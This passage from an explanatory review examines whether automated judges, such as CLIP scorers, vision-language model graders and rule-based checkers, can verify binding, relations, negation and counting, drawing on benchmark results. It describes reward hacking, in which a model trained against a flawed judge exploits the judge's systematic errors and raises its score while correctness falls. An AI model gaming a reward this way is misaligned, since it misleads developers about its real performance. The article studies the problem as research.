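# Can Automated Judges Verify Relational and Compositional Correctness?

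## Automated judges and the errors of structure they must catch

An automated judge is a model or program that scores another model's output or decides whether it is correct. Developers rely on judges to rank systems, clean training data and supply rewards in training, because people cannot check everything that models now produce. A judge has to recognise the things an output contains and check for compositional correctness, which means that the output combines those things as the request says.

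*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of text-to-image generators, discusses the prompt "two blue cubes to the left of a vase with no flowers". An image can contain cubes, a vase and the colour blue and still be wrong. It may show three cubes, which is an error of count, or white cubes and a blue vase, which is an error of binding because the attribute is on the wrong object. The cubes may stand to the right of the vase, which reverses the relation, or the vase may hold tulips, which ignores the negation. Any one of these structural errors can leave most of the picture correct. They are also common with prompts of this kind. Vatsa and colleagues report that generators meet several such requirements at once less often than their success rates on each requirement alone would predict.

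The same errors take other forms in text. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain identical words but describe different events, so the reader has to bind each person to a role. Word order alone does not determine the roles, because in "The lawyer was treated by the doctor" the lawyer comes first but the doctor still acts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) uses sentences like these to test whether a language model's internal state encodes the roles. It measures the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer", which should be positive when the doctor acts and negative when the doctor is treated. The log-odds were +8.75 and +8.37 for the two sentences in which the doctor acts, and −1.00 and −2.38 for the two in which the lawyer acts. In this example, at least, the model's internal state encoded more than which words were present.

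Order also matters. "The firm cut its safety staff, and then the accident happened" implies that the cuts were to blame, which the reverse order would not. The logic of a mathematical solution depends on the order of its steps. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, shuffled the steps of correct solutions to make flawed ones that still end in the right answer.

Negation and quantifiers add the problem of scope, the part of a sentence that a word such as "not" or "every" applies to. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) contrasts "Every man didn't win", or ∀x(Man(x) → ¬W(x)), with "Some man didn't win", or ∃x(Man(x) ∧ ¬W(x)). Under these formulas, the first sentence means that no man won, while the second means that at least one man didn't win, though others may have. In everyday English, "Every man didn't win" can also mean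 that not every man won, which is what the second sentence means. A judge that only detects the word "not" will get such cases wrong.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge for images is an embedding scorer. The best-known one, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers). The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this score directly as a training reward. Because the score is a single number, it doesn't separately record details such as which object is blue. *PromptEcho* (2026) calls the comparison too coarse to capture complex agreement between text and image.

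A prompted model is more flexible. The developer gives a general-purpose model grading instructions, the original request and the output, and the model returns a score or verdict, usually with a written justification. The judge is a language model for text and, for images, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

A detector pipeline starts from a machine-readable version of the prompt that lists the objects, their number and their colours. Object detectors locate what is in the image, and a program compares the findings with the list. *Explicit Critic Guidance* uses the GenEval pipeline to score an image 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. The program checks relations by arithmetic on the boxes that the detector draws. Vatsa and colleagues, for instance, count one object as "on" another if the bottom edge of the upper box lies within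 a small distance of the top edge of the lower box and the boxes overlap horizontally. This check is symbolic, meaning that a program applies fixed rules, but its inputs come from a neural detector that can miss an object.

Logic and proof checkers need no neural component. They accept or reject a formal object, such as a logical rule or a proof written in the language Lean. Their guarantee covers only what has been formalized. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, notes that Lean certifies the formal statement but cannot certify that the statement expresses the intended problem. Cruder rule-based programs compare a final answer with an answer key, and they mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit that the review covers, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically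 identical to the reference.

The remaining kind of judge is the trained critic, a model trained specifically to detect errors. It takes the same input as a prompted model and returns a score, a verdict or a list of faults. Some judges only partly fit this description. *PromptEcho* describes VisionReward as a VLM fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions about image quality, with a learned formula that combines the answers into one score. Preference scorers such as HPSv2.1 and PickScore learn from people's choices between images, so their scores mix faithfulness to the prompt with visual appeal.

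### Three ways of asking a model judge

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, distinguish three common set-ups for VLM judges, and the same three exist for text.

In single-answer scoring, the judge grades one output on its own. This is the most common and convenient arrangement because it needs only the request and the output, but the grades can be unreliable. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) found that three VLM judges often gave a score near 3 to responses that deserved a 1, and marked good responses down, which pulled scores towards the middle of the scale. A developer who accepts every output above a fixed score would let many bad ones through.

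In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Judges tend to favour the output in one position, so Khan and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. A comparison only ranks the outputs, so the judge still picks a winner when both images put the flowers in the vase.

Reference-guided scoring gives the judge a known good output to compare against. It suits tasks with one right answer, but the reference can mislead the judge when many different answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave a language-model judge a news article and a summary to check. Adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of the precision the judge had gained from having the article.

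### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. If a generator produces 100 images and 60 are correct, the judge can make at most 40 false acceptances and 60 false rejections.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct images | 54 | 6 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Wrong images | 10 (false acceptances) | 30 | 40 |

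The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong images that the judge accepts, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct images that it rejects, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the two rates this way for programs that check model answers. Plain accuracy, 84% in the table, can make a judge look better than it is, since a judge that accepted everything would still score 60%. Kumar and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of wrong outputs the judge flags and the share of correct outputs it accepts. The judge in the table scores 82.5% on this measure, and one that accepts everything scores 50%.

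The same judge's approvals are less reliable when the generator is weaker. If only 20 of the 100 images were correct, the judge would accept 18 correct images and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of the images it accepted would be wrong.

Real judges can accept flawed solutions more often than they reject sound ones. Sun and colleagues asked nine reasoning models to grade mathematical solutions that had correct answers but broken reasoning, such as missing or shuffled steps. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed about 17% of them as flawless, and GPT-5 passed 48%. None of the nine rejected more than 9.5% of sound solutions. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself, so a lack of mathematical ability does not explain the result. Sun and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models often worked out the answer on their own and then confirmed that it matched,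 which tells them little about the steps in between.

### Benchmarks, data filters and rewards

When a judge overlooks a structural error on a benchmark, the false acceptance inflates the system's score and may put the wrong system on top. In data filtering, it leaves a bad example in the next model's training set. *BlendFusion* (2026), for example, computes a CLIP score for each synthetic image and its caption and discards the pairs below a threshold. *CameraEditor* (2026) has a VLM grade each pair of original and edited images from 0 to 10 and keeps only the pairs that reach a minimum on all five criteria.

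Judges also supply rewards for training. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, describes an image model that was rewarded for matching the prompt, as scored against a rubric, as well as for visual appeal and legible text. For image editing, the team used a checklist written for each instruction and made the reward depend on whether the edit followed the instruction at all.

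Such training is a form of reinforcement learning. The generator produces several outputs for each prompt, and the judge scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the generator's weights to make outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Over many rounds, the generator comes to produce more of the outputs that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are correct.

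This is why false acceptances matter most here. A false rejection withholds credit from good work, which slows learning and can lower the final result, but a false acceptance gives credit to bad work. The effect depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern. If the judge in the table erred at random, a correct image would receive an average score of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.25. The gap of 0.65 equals 1 minus the two error rates. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they reviewed that learning mostly just slows while this gap stays positive. Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm because the generator can learn the pattern. In one experiment in their review, a checker that wrongly accepted answers with the keyword "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Raising the judge's score without achieving what it should measure is called reward hacking, and it also occurs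 in image generators.

A judge that overlooks swapped colours makes systematic errors, and its reward gives the generator no reason to stop swapping colours. Training may even make such images more frequent if they are easier to produce or score better on other grounds, such as looks. The developer may not notice. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that what a developer observes during training is in general not enough to detect the errors that the judge accepts. Detecting them requires additional evidence about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of outputs.

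A practical test of a judge is whether its verdict changes when the right parts are in the wrong arrangement. If it does not, one can ask whether smaller questions, symbolic checks or special training repair the judge, and how often the repaired judge rejects correct outputs.

### Where a judge can fail

When a judge accepts a structural error, the fault may lie in perception, in coverage or in scoring.

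In a failure of perception, the judge never detects the structure, sometimes because its input lacks the necessary material. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, an assistant answered that its source passages did not allow an estimate of the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found no fault in any of three runs. When it was also given the passages, which contained a price range, it flagged the answer. A better model cannot make up for a missing source unless its general knowledge happens to cover the gap.

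In other cases the model encodes the right answer but does not use it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked two VLMs about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. They then trained small classifiers on the models' internal states to test whether those states contained the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. They estimate that this was so for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. A better image encoder would do little to fix these errors. However, the two models are small and the questions concerned attributes, so the figures may not carry over to relations or to the larger models that usually serve as judges. *ROLECUE* (2026) offers a way to look for the same failure in relations. It asks a VLM who is pushing whom in an image, who is pushing whom according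 to a sentence, and whether the sentence fits the image. A model that answers the first two questions correctly but the third incorrectly has failed to compare the image with the sentence.

A failure of coverage occurs when the judge is not asked about the error. A checklist with the questions "Are there cubes?", "Is anything blue?" and "Is there a vase?" will pass white cubes beside a blue vase, however accurately the judge answers. Open questions also leave gaps. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted errors in clinical notes and gave language-model judges both the note and the transcript of the consultation. Across eight judge designs, the judges scored the flawed note below the intact version 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%.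 Rewording the question did not produce usable detection. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but one version of this method still caught only 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with 2.7% false alarms, and another caught 36.9%, with 6.2%. Decomposition, which splits a judgement into smaller questions, is meant to remedy this kind of failure, though small error rates on single questions add up over a long prompt.

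A scoring failure occurs when a judge identifies a problem but its score does not reflect it. Sun and colleagues give an example in which GPT-6 Astra graded a circular solution to a word problem about toy trucks. The solution cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserted the answer. The model wrote that the named principles justified nothing, but it credited the student with an equation the student had never written and awarded full marks. Khan and colleagues also found judges that named an error in their justifications without changing the score, most often when grading a single output. But counting those justifications as detections raised the overall detection rate only slightly. In their test of one Gemini-based judge's justifications, most of the missed errors appeared in neither the score nor the explanation.

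## Captions with the same words in a different order

Researchers can test whether a judge checks structure by giving it two captions with the same words in different orders, only one of which fits the image. A judge that only detects which things are present has no basis for choosing between the two captions. CLIP and its successors have been tested this way since 2022, and embedding scorers still fail most versions of the test.

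### How CLIP scores a match

CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately and compares only the two final vectors, so it never matches a particular word with a particular part of the image.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song et al., 2025) reports that the encoders learned from batches of 32,768 captioned images. Contrastive training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. Suppose an image shows a red cube and a blue sphere, while the other captions describe dogs, kitchens and football matches. The words "cube" and "sphere" are enough to rule out nearly all of them. Batches hardly ever contain a caption such as "a blue cube and a red sphere", which would force the encoders to register which colour belongs to which object.

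An extreme case is a bag-of-words model, a text encoder that gives each word a vector and adds the vectors up. The sum doesn't depend on word order, so "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" get the same vector, and any given image gets the same score with both.

CLIP can barely tell such captions apart when it matches images with text. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) had it choose between the correct caption and one with the same words swapped around, using three sets of computer-generated scenes. It chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

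### Winoground and ARO

The best-known test of this kind is Winoground, which Thrush and colleagues published in 2022. It has 400 examples, each with two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people". The model being tested scores all four image-caption pairs. Suppose the scores for one example are as follows, where image A belongs with caption A and image B with caption B.

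| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Image B | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The model passes the text test if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other, as it does here. It passes the image test if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other. The model fails this test because caption B scores 0.30 with image A and only 0.26 with image B. The group test requires passing both, so the model fails that too. The text, image and group scores are the percentages of examples that pass each test.

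Random scores would pass the text test 25% of the time, because it consists of two comparisons, each with a 50% chance of being right. The same is true of the image test. The group test requires the two correct pairings to have the two highest scores of the four. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible rankings, so random scores would pass 16.7% of the time.

*Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) reports that the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP had a text score of 31%, an image score of 11.25% and a group score of 9%. A model can score below chance because it is insensitive to word order, without having learned the wrong answers. If both captions have nearly the same vector, both will score higher with the same image, and the model fails the image test. A perfect bag-of-words model would produce only ties and score zero.

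Newer embedding scorers have improved little. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 14 of them on Winoground, and the best, SigLIP-2 SO400M, scored 15.2%. Generative models, which process the image and caption together, do much better if they are large enough. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) scored GPT-4.1 by the probability the model gave to the answer that the image and caption match.

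| System | Kind | Winoground group score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | Generative | 7.25 | Zhu and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Embedding scorer | 9.0 | Anudeep and Poddar |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M | Embedding scorer | 15.2 | Delisle and Perona |
| Random scores | | 16.7 | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Generative | 30.0 | Anudeep and Poddar |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 69.75 | Zhu and colleagues |
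| People (estimate) | | 85.5 | Zhu and colleagues |

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and much stronger models have replaced it, so today's frontier models presumably score higher. On ColorSwap, a similar test limited to colours, GPT-4.1 already scored 91%, compared with 12% for a version of CLIP.

ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) is a larger benchmark that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2023. It gives the model an image and two captions, one correct and one with its words rearranged. The attribution test swaps the properties of two objects, and the relation test swaps the objects themselves, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Koishigarina and colleagues report that CLIP scored 63% on both tests, where guessing would score 50%. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained on swapped captions, scored 71% on attribution and 81% on relation.

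A good score on ARO is now weak evidence of understanding, because a model can reject some wrong captions, such as one about grass eating a horse, without looking at the image. Anudeep and Poddar summarise later work that found patterns that give away ARO's wrong captions, and showed that methods which ignore the image rival CLIP on most benchmarks of this type. NegCLIP's gains also did not carry over to Winoground, where Delisle and Perona measured a group score of 8.0% for NegCLIP and 7.5% for the original CLIP.

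A successor called SugarCrepe uses more fluent wrong captions, but in the categories where the wrong caption adds an object or attribute, choosing the shorter caption is right more than 98% of the time. Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, also note that SugarCrepe's correct captions are more likely than its wrong ones to occur in training data.

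Winoground avoids this problem because each caption is correct for one of the two images. But some of its examples require common sense or the ability to notice small visual details, as well as attention to word order. Winoground also uses photographs that were searched for separately for each caption, so the two images often differ in setting, layout and style.

### Changing one thing at a time

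Delisle and Perona built CompoSET to remove those differences. They started from 80 realistic generated scenes and had an image model change one detail at a time, which produced 1,776 pairs. On average, 8% of the pixels differ between the two images in a pair, compared with about 97% in Winoground. None of the 22 embedding scorers they tested did better than chance, and the best had a group score of 13.9%.

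The 22 scorers' group scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4% when the edit changed one object's colour, say from red to blue, but 21 of them scored 5.8% or less when it swapped the colours of two objects. The scorers could often detect that a colour was present but not which object had it. Delisle and Perona infer that the encoders systematically favour the wrong assignment, but a scorer that treated the two captions as identical would also score near zero. The one exception, DreamLIP, was trained on detailed descriptions of each image and scored 18.6% on the swaps, about what guessing would give.

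*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) tests whether the surroundings matter by generating two versions of each combination of objects. The minimal version has a plain caption, such as "a monitor to the left of a bicycle on a white background", and a matching image. In the contextual version, a language model rewrites the caption to place the objects in a realistic setting, such as a photography studio, and an image generator draws the scene. An object detector and a VLM then filter out images that do not match their captions. The benchmark has about 175,000 images and covers colours and four spatial relations.

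Each image comes with two tests. In the Swap Benchmark, the wrong captions rearrange the colours or the objects, which gives one wrong caption for two objects and five for three. The Confusion Benchmark also allows repetition, so "a red cube and a red sphere" can be a wrong caption for an image of a red cube and a blue sphere. This gives 15 wrong captions for two objects and 728 for three.

All 20 embedding scorers did better than chance on the two-object colour swaps, and the best got 74% of the minimal images right. With three objects, they scored between 13.9% and 19.2%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. Failure to recognise colours does not explain this drop, since two of the leading models identified a single object's colour about 90% of the time against a white background.

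Scores were lower still on the Confusion Benchmark, where the best model got 54.3% with two objects and 11.9% with three. Sbrolli and colleagues see this as a weakness that goes beyond ignoring word order, because people scored about 96% on both tests. Part of the drop reflects the larger number of options. The errors still suggest a problem with binding colours to objects, since only a few of the 15 two-object alternatives swap the colours, yet these drew 46.9% of the wrong choices. Given how the alternatives were built, the benchmark also appears to count "a blue sphere and a red cube" as wrong when the caption is "a red cube and a blue sphere", although both describe the same image, so some recorded errors may be correct answers.

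Sbrolli and colleagues compared minimal and contextual versions of the same combinations. Context helped with spatial relations, raising one model's accuracy on three-object swaps by 17.4 percentage points. It made colour binding worse, which they attribute to the other coloured things in a realistic scene. The evidence that context hurts colour binding is weaker. In the matched comparison, the strongest models lost only about one to three points on the colour swaps, though one lost 10.5 on the two-object Confusion test. In the larger sets, where the two versions do not cover the same combinations, all 20 models did better on two-object colour swaps with context.

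### Can one vector record which colour goes where?

Kang and colleagues argue that CLIP's failures come from the geometry of its embedding space and that retraining cannot remove them. Their argument about binding has three steps, in which i(·) denotes an image's vector and t(·) denotes a text's vector.

1. An image of a cube and a sphere should be close to the vectors for "cube" and "sphere" and far from those of all other objects. Kang and colleagues take the ideal position to be the one that maximises the first two similarities minus all the others. If the object vectors point evenly in all directions, they add up to roughly zero, and the ideal position lies along the sum i(cube) + i(sphere).
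2. A red cube should still be closer to a blue cube than to any other kind of object, so its colour can shift the vector only a little. The shift should also point towards "red". This gives i(red cube) = (1 − δ)·i(cube) + p·t(red), where δ is small and p is the size of the shift. If cubes and spheres are equally associated with red, p is the same for a red sphere. The shift towards blue has a size q, which is also the same for both objects.
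3. By the first step, the vector for a red cube and a blue sphere lies along the sum of the two separate vectors, (1 − δ)·[i(cube) + i(sphere)] + p·t(red) + q·t(blue). The vector for a blue cube and a red sphere lies along the sum of exactly the same terms. The two images therefore share one vector, and no score computed from it can tell them apart.

Kang and colleagues give similar arguments for spatial relations and negation. The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Their condition for two-object images requires only that each image be closer to its own objects than to others. Many positions besides the exact sum satisfy this, and the differences among them could encode which colour belongs to which object. They also show that the result holds under random variation in the colour shift, but this does not cover a shift that differs systematically between red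 cubes and red spheres.

Measurements by Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that CLIP's vectors hold some information about which colour belongs to which object. They trained linear classifiers to read the colour of a named object from CLIP's vectors for scenes with two objects, then tested them on combinations of colour and object that were absent from the training data. The classifiers were right 96% of the time for image vectors and 100% for text vectors, compared with 12% for guessing. They could not have done this if swapping the two objects' colours left the vector unchanged.

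CLIP's image and text encoders don't record binding in the same way. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform the text vectors before comparing them with the image vectors. Accuracy in choosing between the correct and swapped captions rose from 58% to 95%. They argue that this mismatch arose because CLIP's original training never depended on binding.

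That result counters the claim of strict impossibility, at least for simple scenes with two objects, but it does not show that one vector is enough in general. The image classifiers' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% as scenes became more crowded. On real photographs, the matrix raised accuracy only from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribution test and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions.

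In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) kept the encoders but replaced the comparison of whole vectors. They cut the image into overlapping crops and the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", and matched each phrase with the crop most similar to it. The final score is the average over these matches and the full caption. On synthetic scenes where the wrong caption swaps properties, average group scores for five models rose from 1–9% to 25–56%.

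The gain depended on the type of error. CLIP's group score for colour rose from 1.5% to 76.5%, but its score for size reached only 4.7%, and its score for quantity fell from 3.3% to 2.5%. A likely reason is that a close crop of a cube shows its colour but not how large it is compared with its neighbours or how many others there are. Breaking up the image and caption corrects binding errors when the evidence for each phrase lies in one part of the image.

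Kang and colleagues also propose a fix that keeps more than one vector. They compare every word with every small patch of the image and train a small network to score the resulting grid. On a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%, this raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7%.

### Does the group score understate ability?

Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the low scores to the measure. They propose a group matching score, which requires only that the correct pairing have a higher total than the swapped one. In the table of scores above, the correct pairing totals 0.31 + 0.26 = 0.57 and the swapped one totals 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, so the example passes, although it failed the group test.

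On Winoground, the score for one version of CLIP rises from 7.25% to 60%, for a SigLIP model from 10.25% to 67%, and for GPT-4.1 from 69.75% to 91.4%, above the human estimate of 85.5%. However, random scores now pass half the time instead of one time in six, so CLIP is only 10 points above chance, while GPT-4.1 is more than 41 points above it. The human estimate also isn't directly comparable, because it comes from the stricter group score.

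Zhu and colleagues then use the matches as training data, a method they call test-time matching. The model pairs the images and captions in the test set without being given the right answers. It keeps the pairings with the largest margins, trains on them as if they were correct, and repeats the process with a lower threshold. Test-time matching raised SigLIP from 67% to 72.5%. It also helped on benchmarks with a single image per example, where the two measures coincide, so its gains don't come only from a more lenient measure.

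Anudeep and Poddar worked out how much of CLIP's failure the measure can explain. They removed from each image's vector the part that points towards the average of the two captions, which represents the content the captions share. This doesn't change which caption scores higher for each image, but it stops one image from outscoring the other on shared content alone. CLIP's group score rose from 9% to 31%, and they prove that the corrected group score must equal the text score. The remaining 69% of examples fail because at least one image scores higher with the wrong caption. For examples that reverse a relation, the corrected group score was only 22.7%.

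The strict measure therefore explains why CLIP scores below chance, but CLIP still chooses captions poorly after the correction. The correction is also of little use to a judge, because group matching requires two images and two captions known to pair off one to one, while a judge usually has one request and one or more candidate images. A developer could write a swapped version of the request and check which version fits an image better. But the text test consists of two such comparisons, and CLIP gets both right in only 31% of examples, compared with 25% for guessing.

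The image test is the closest match to the task of a judge that supplies rewards, which has to rank the correct images highest among several generated for one prompt. Anudeep and Poddar found that in 60% of CLIP's failures on this test, the correct pairings had the higher total score, but one image matched the shared content so well that it scored higher under both captions. In training, such an image would receive the higher reward even if its colours or roles were reversed.

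### Models that read the image and caption together

Generative VLMs don't use the single-vector comparison, and they are much better than embedding scorers at simple swaps. Sbrolli and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on Auto-Comp. On three-object colour swaps, where the embedding scorers performed near chance, these models were right 82% to 90% of the time. Gemma-3-12B had also helped filter the images, which may have inflated its score, but the other two models did about as well.

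Size alone does not explain the difference. *CORE* (2026) reports scores for two models with two billion parameters each on a harder version of SugarCrepe. An embedding model scored 0.51 on swapped attributes and 0.38 on swapped objects, while a reranker, which processes the image and caption together, scored 0.83 and 0.69.

Relations and repeated elements remain difficult. The three generative models scored only 41% to 55% on three-object spatial swaps with white backgrounds, and 32% to 40% on the three-object colour version of the Confusion Benchmark. On 200 of CompoSET's pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12% and 13%. Newer models have since surpassed all three. Gemini was also sensitive to the order of the options, picking the image that fitted a caption 76.5% of the time when that image came first and 30% when it came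 second.

Unlike an embedding scorer, a generative judge can also be affected by the text around the question. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correct Answers*, studied this with ten models and six tasks involving attributes and relations. In one experiment, they wrote a spatial claim as three fields and varied only the field names. A cup to the left of a bowl could be written with names that gave the objects' roles, such as "subject=cup", and a named field for the relation, or with neutral names such as "part1=cup". When the relation field was already named, naming the objects' roles as well raised Qwen3's accuracy from 68.4% to 73.0% but lowered that of its predecessor, Qwen2, from 67.1% to 63.7%.

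In a second experiment, the researchers kept the question the same and added a hint that either repeated the question's assignment of roles or swapped it. They told the models to answer the question even if the hint was inaccurate. Without a hint, Qwen3 was right 81.5% of the time. The faithful hint made almost no difference, but the swapped hint lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points, and by 10.6 points on a second set of 48 images. GPT-4.1-mini showed no clear loss on either set. On the second set, the accuracy gap between faithful and swapped hints was wider for both models when the fields followed the natural order of subject, relation and reference object.

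False role information made Qwen3 perform worse, but a comparison of the two hints alone would have suggested that correct information helped it. This matters for judges that work in stages, because a mistake in an early description of the image can lead to a wrong final verdict.

Ma and colleagues tried two fixes on Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini. The first, clearer wording, made the models better at identifying whether the hint agreed with the claim, but it did not consistently improve their judgements of the image. The second was to ask where the cup is relative to the bowl, with "left" and "right" as possible answers, instead of asking whether the cup is to the left of the bowl. This partly reduced the errors from some of the hints. With this format, the model only has to report the relation it finds in the image, and a program can compare the answer with the request.

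## Counting and negation

To check an image for three cubes, a judge has to find every cube and count each one once. To check for a vase with no flowers, it has to search for flowers and find none. Matching words with parts of the image is not enough for either task. Models that process images and text tend to report the number of parts an object usually has rather than the number shown, and to treat something the text excludes as if it were requested.

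### Familiar things with the wrong number of parts

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known things to have an unusual number of parts, then asked VLMs to count the parts. A chicken might have three legs, or an Adidas-style shoe four stripes. The questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", did not suggest an answer. Their benchmark, VLMBias, has 464 pictures in seven domains. Each picture comes in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

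The researchers first checked that the models knew the subjects. Five leading models from the first half of 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the benchmark, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers were the wrong ones the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern.

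| Domain | Alteration | Correct (%) | Predicted wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos of cars and shoes | A changed number of stripes, rings or points | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced in the starting position | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26 | 93.45 |
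| Optical illusions | Shapes changed so that the well-known answer is false | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |

The average overstates how well the models counted. The illusion questions have yes-or-no answers and half of the illusions are unaltered, so guessing scores 50%. Without the illusion domain, the models were right 11.4% of the time and gave the predicted wrong answer 80.1% of the time.

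The pictures were clear enough that people who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. Even at a fifth of a second, accuracy was 50%.

The models did little better at confirming a description, which is what a judge usually has to do. Asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" or the equivalent in the other domains, they answered correctly for only 25.11% of the altered images. When shown the original and altered animals side by side, they said only 11.76% of the time that the numbers of legs differed. Two of the models gave their most common answer 92.79% of the time over five runs, so a majority vote would usually match the first answer and help little.

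### Telling the models to look carefully

Vo and colleagues tried several ways to focus the models on the image. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely on what was visible raised average accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it by 2.70 points. Telling them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy on animals from 2.12% to 2.80%.

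Stronger hints had mixed results. The researchers showed two models labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, and told them that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. o4-mini gave the usual number in only 13.04% of its answers, down from 97.25%, but most of its answers were now other wrong numbers, and its accuracy reached only 8.30%. A judge could not rely on such a hint anyway, because it has to find out for itself whether the image is unusual.

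Removing the background, or redrawing the subject to look less familiar, raised accuracy across all seven domains from 17.05% to 38.14%. Naming the subject lowered accuracy. When the question mentioned a "Sudoku puzzle" instead of a "puzzle", for example, the average accuracy of two models fell by 4.75 points. This matters for judges because the request they check against normally names the subject.

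Models trained to point at objects did much better on animals. Moondream-2B, a small model, returns a list of coordinates, and a program counts them. It was right about 74.36% of the altered animals. Two larger Molmo models, also trained to point, scored 83% and 90% on animals when they pointed, but they pointed in only about half of their answers. Pointing did not fix counting in general, since Moondream scored 16.91% on logos and 1.79% on game boards.

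*Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that general VLMs often match or surpass specialised counting systems when prompted to locate the objects first. The altered animals are an exception, perhaps because a model can output that it has located four legs without having done so. If the output includes a list of coordinates, the locations can be checked.

### Prior knowledge or poor perception?

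Vo and colleagues argue that the image encoder registers the extra leg, but the language model overrides this information with what it has learned about animals. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output in LLaVA-OneVision, a small VLM, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model's accuracy was 49.71%, about the same as guessing, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Veikherman and colleagues found a similar pattern for colour, material and shape.

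The experiment supports the explanation but does not prove it. An image model had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may partly have detected traces of the editing. The VLM was also right only 65.52% of the time when telling four plain rectangles from five, although a classifier on its last layer made no errors. The model therefore failed to use some of what it had encoded even without a familiar answer to fall back on. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) notes more generally that current benchmarks cannot reliably separate failures of perception from failures in producing the answer or from reliance on shortcuts.

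Counting tests can reduce the influence of prior knowledge by using things that have no usual number. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, with a benchmark called VLMCountBench. A program draws triangles, squares and circles in black outline on a white canvas, all the same size and none overlapping. Each image has one, two or three types of shape, with 1 to 20 of each type, and the model must count each type separately. The table shows the percentage of counts that were exactly right for each of five of the eight models.

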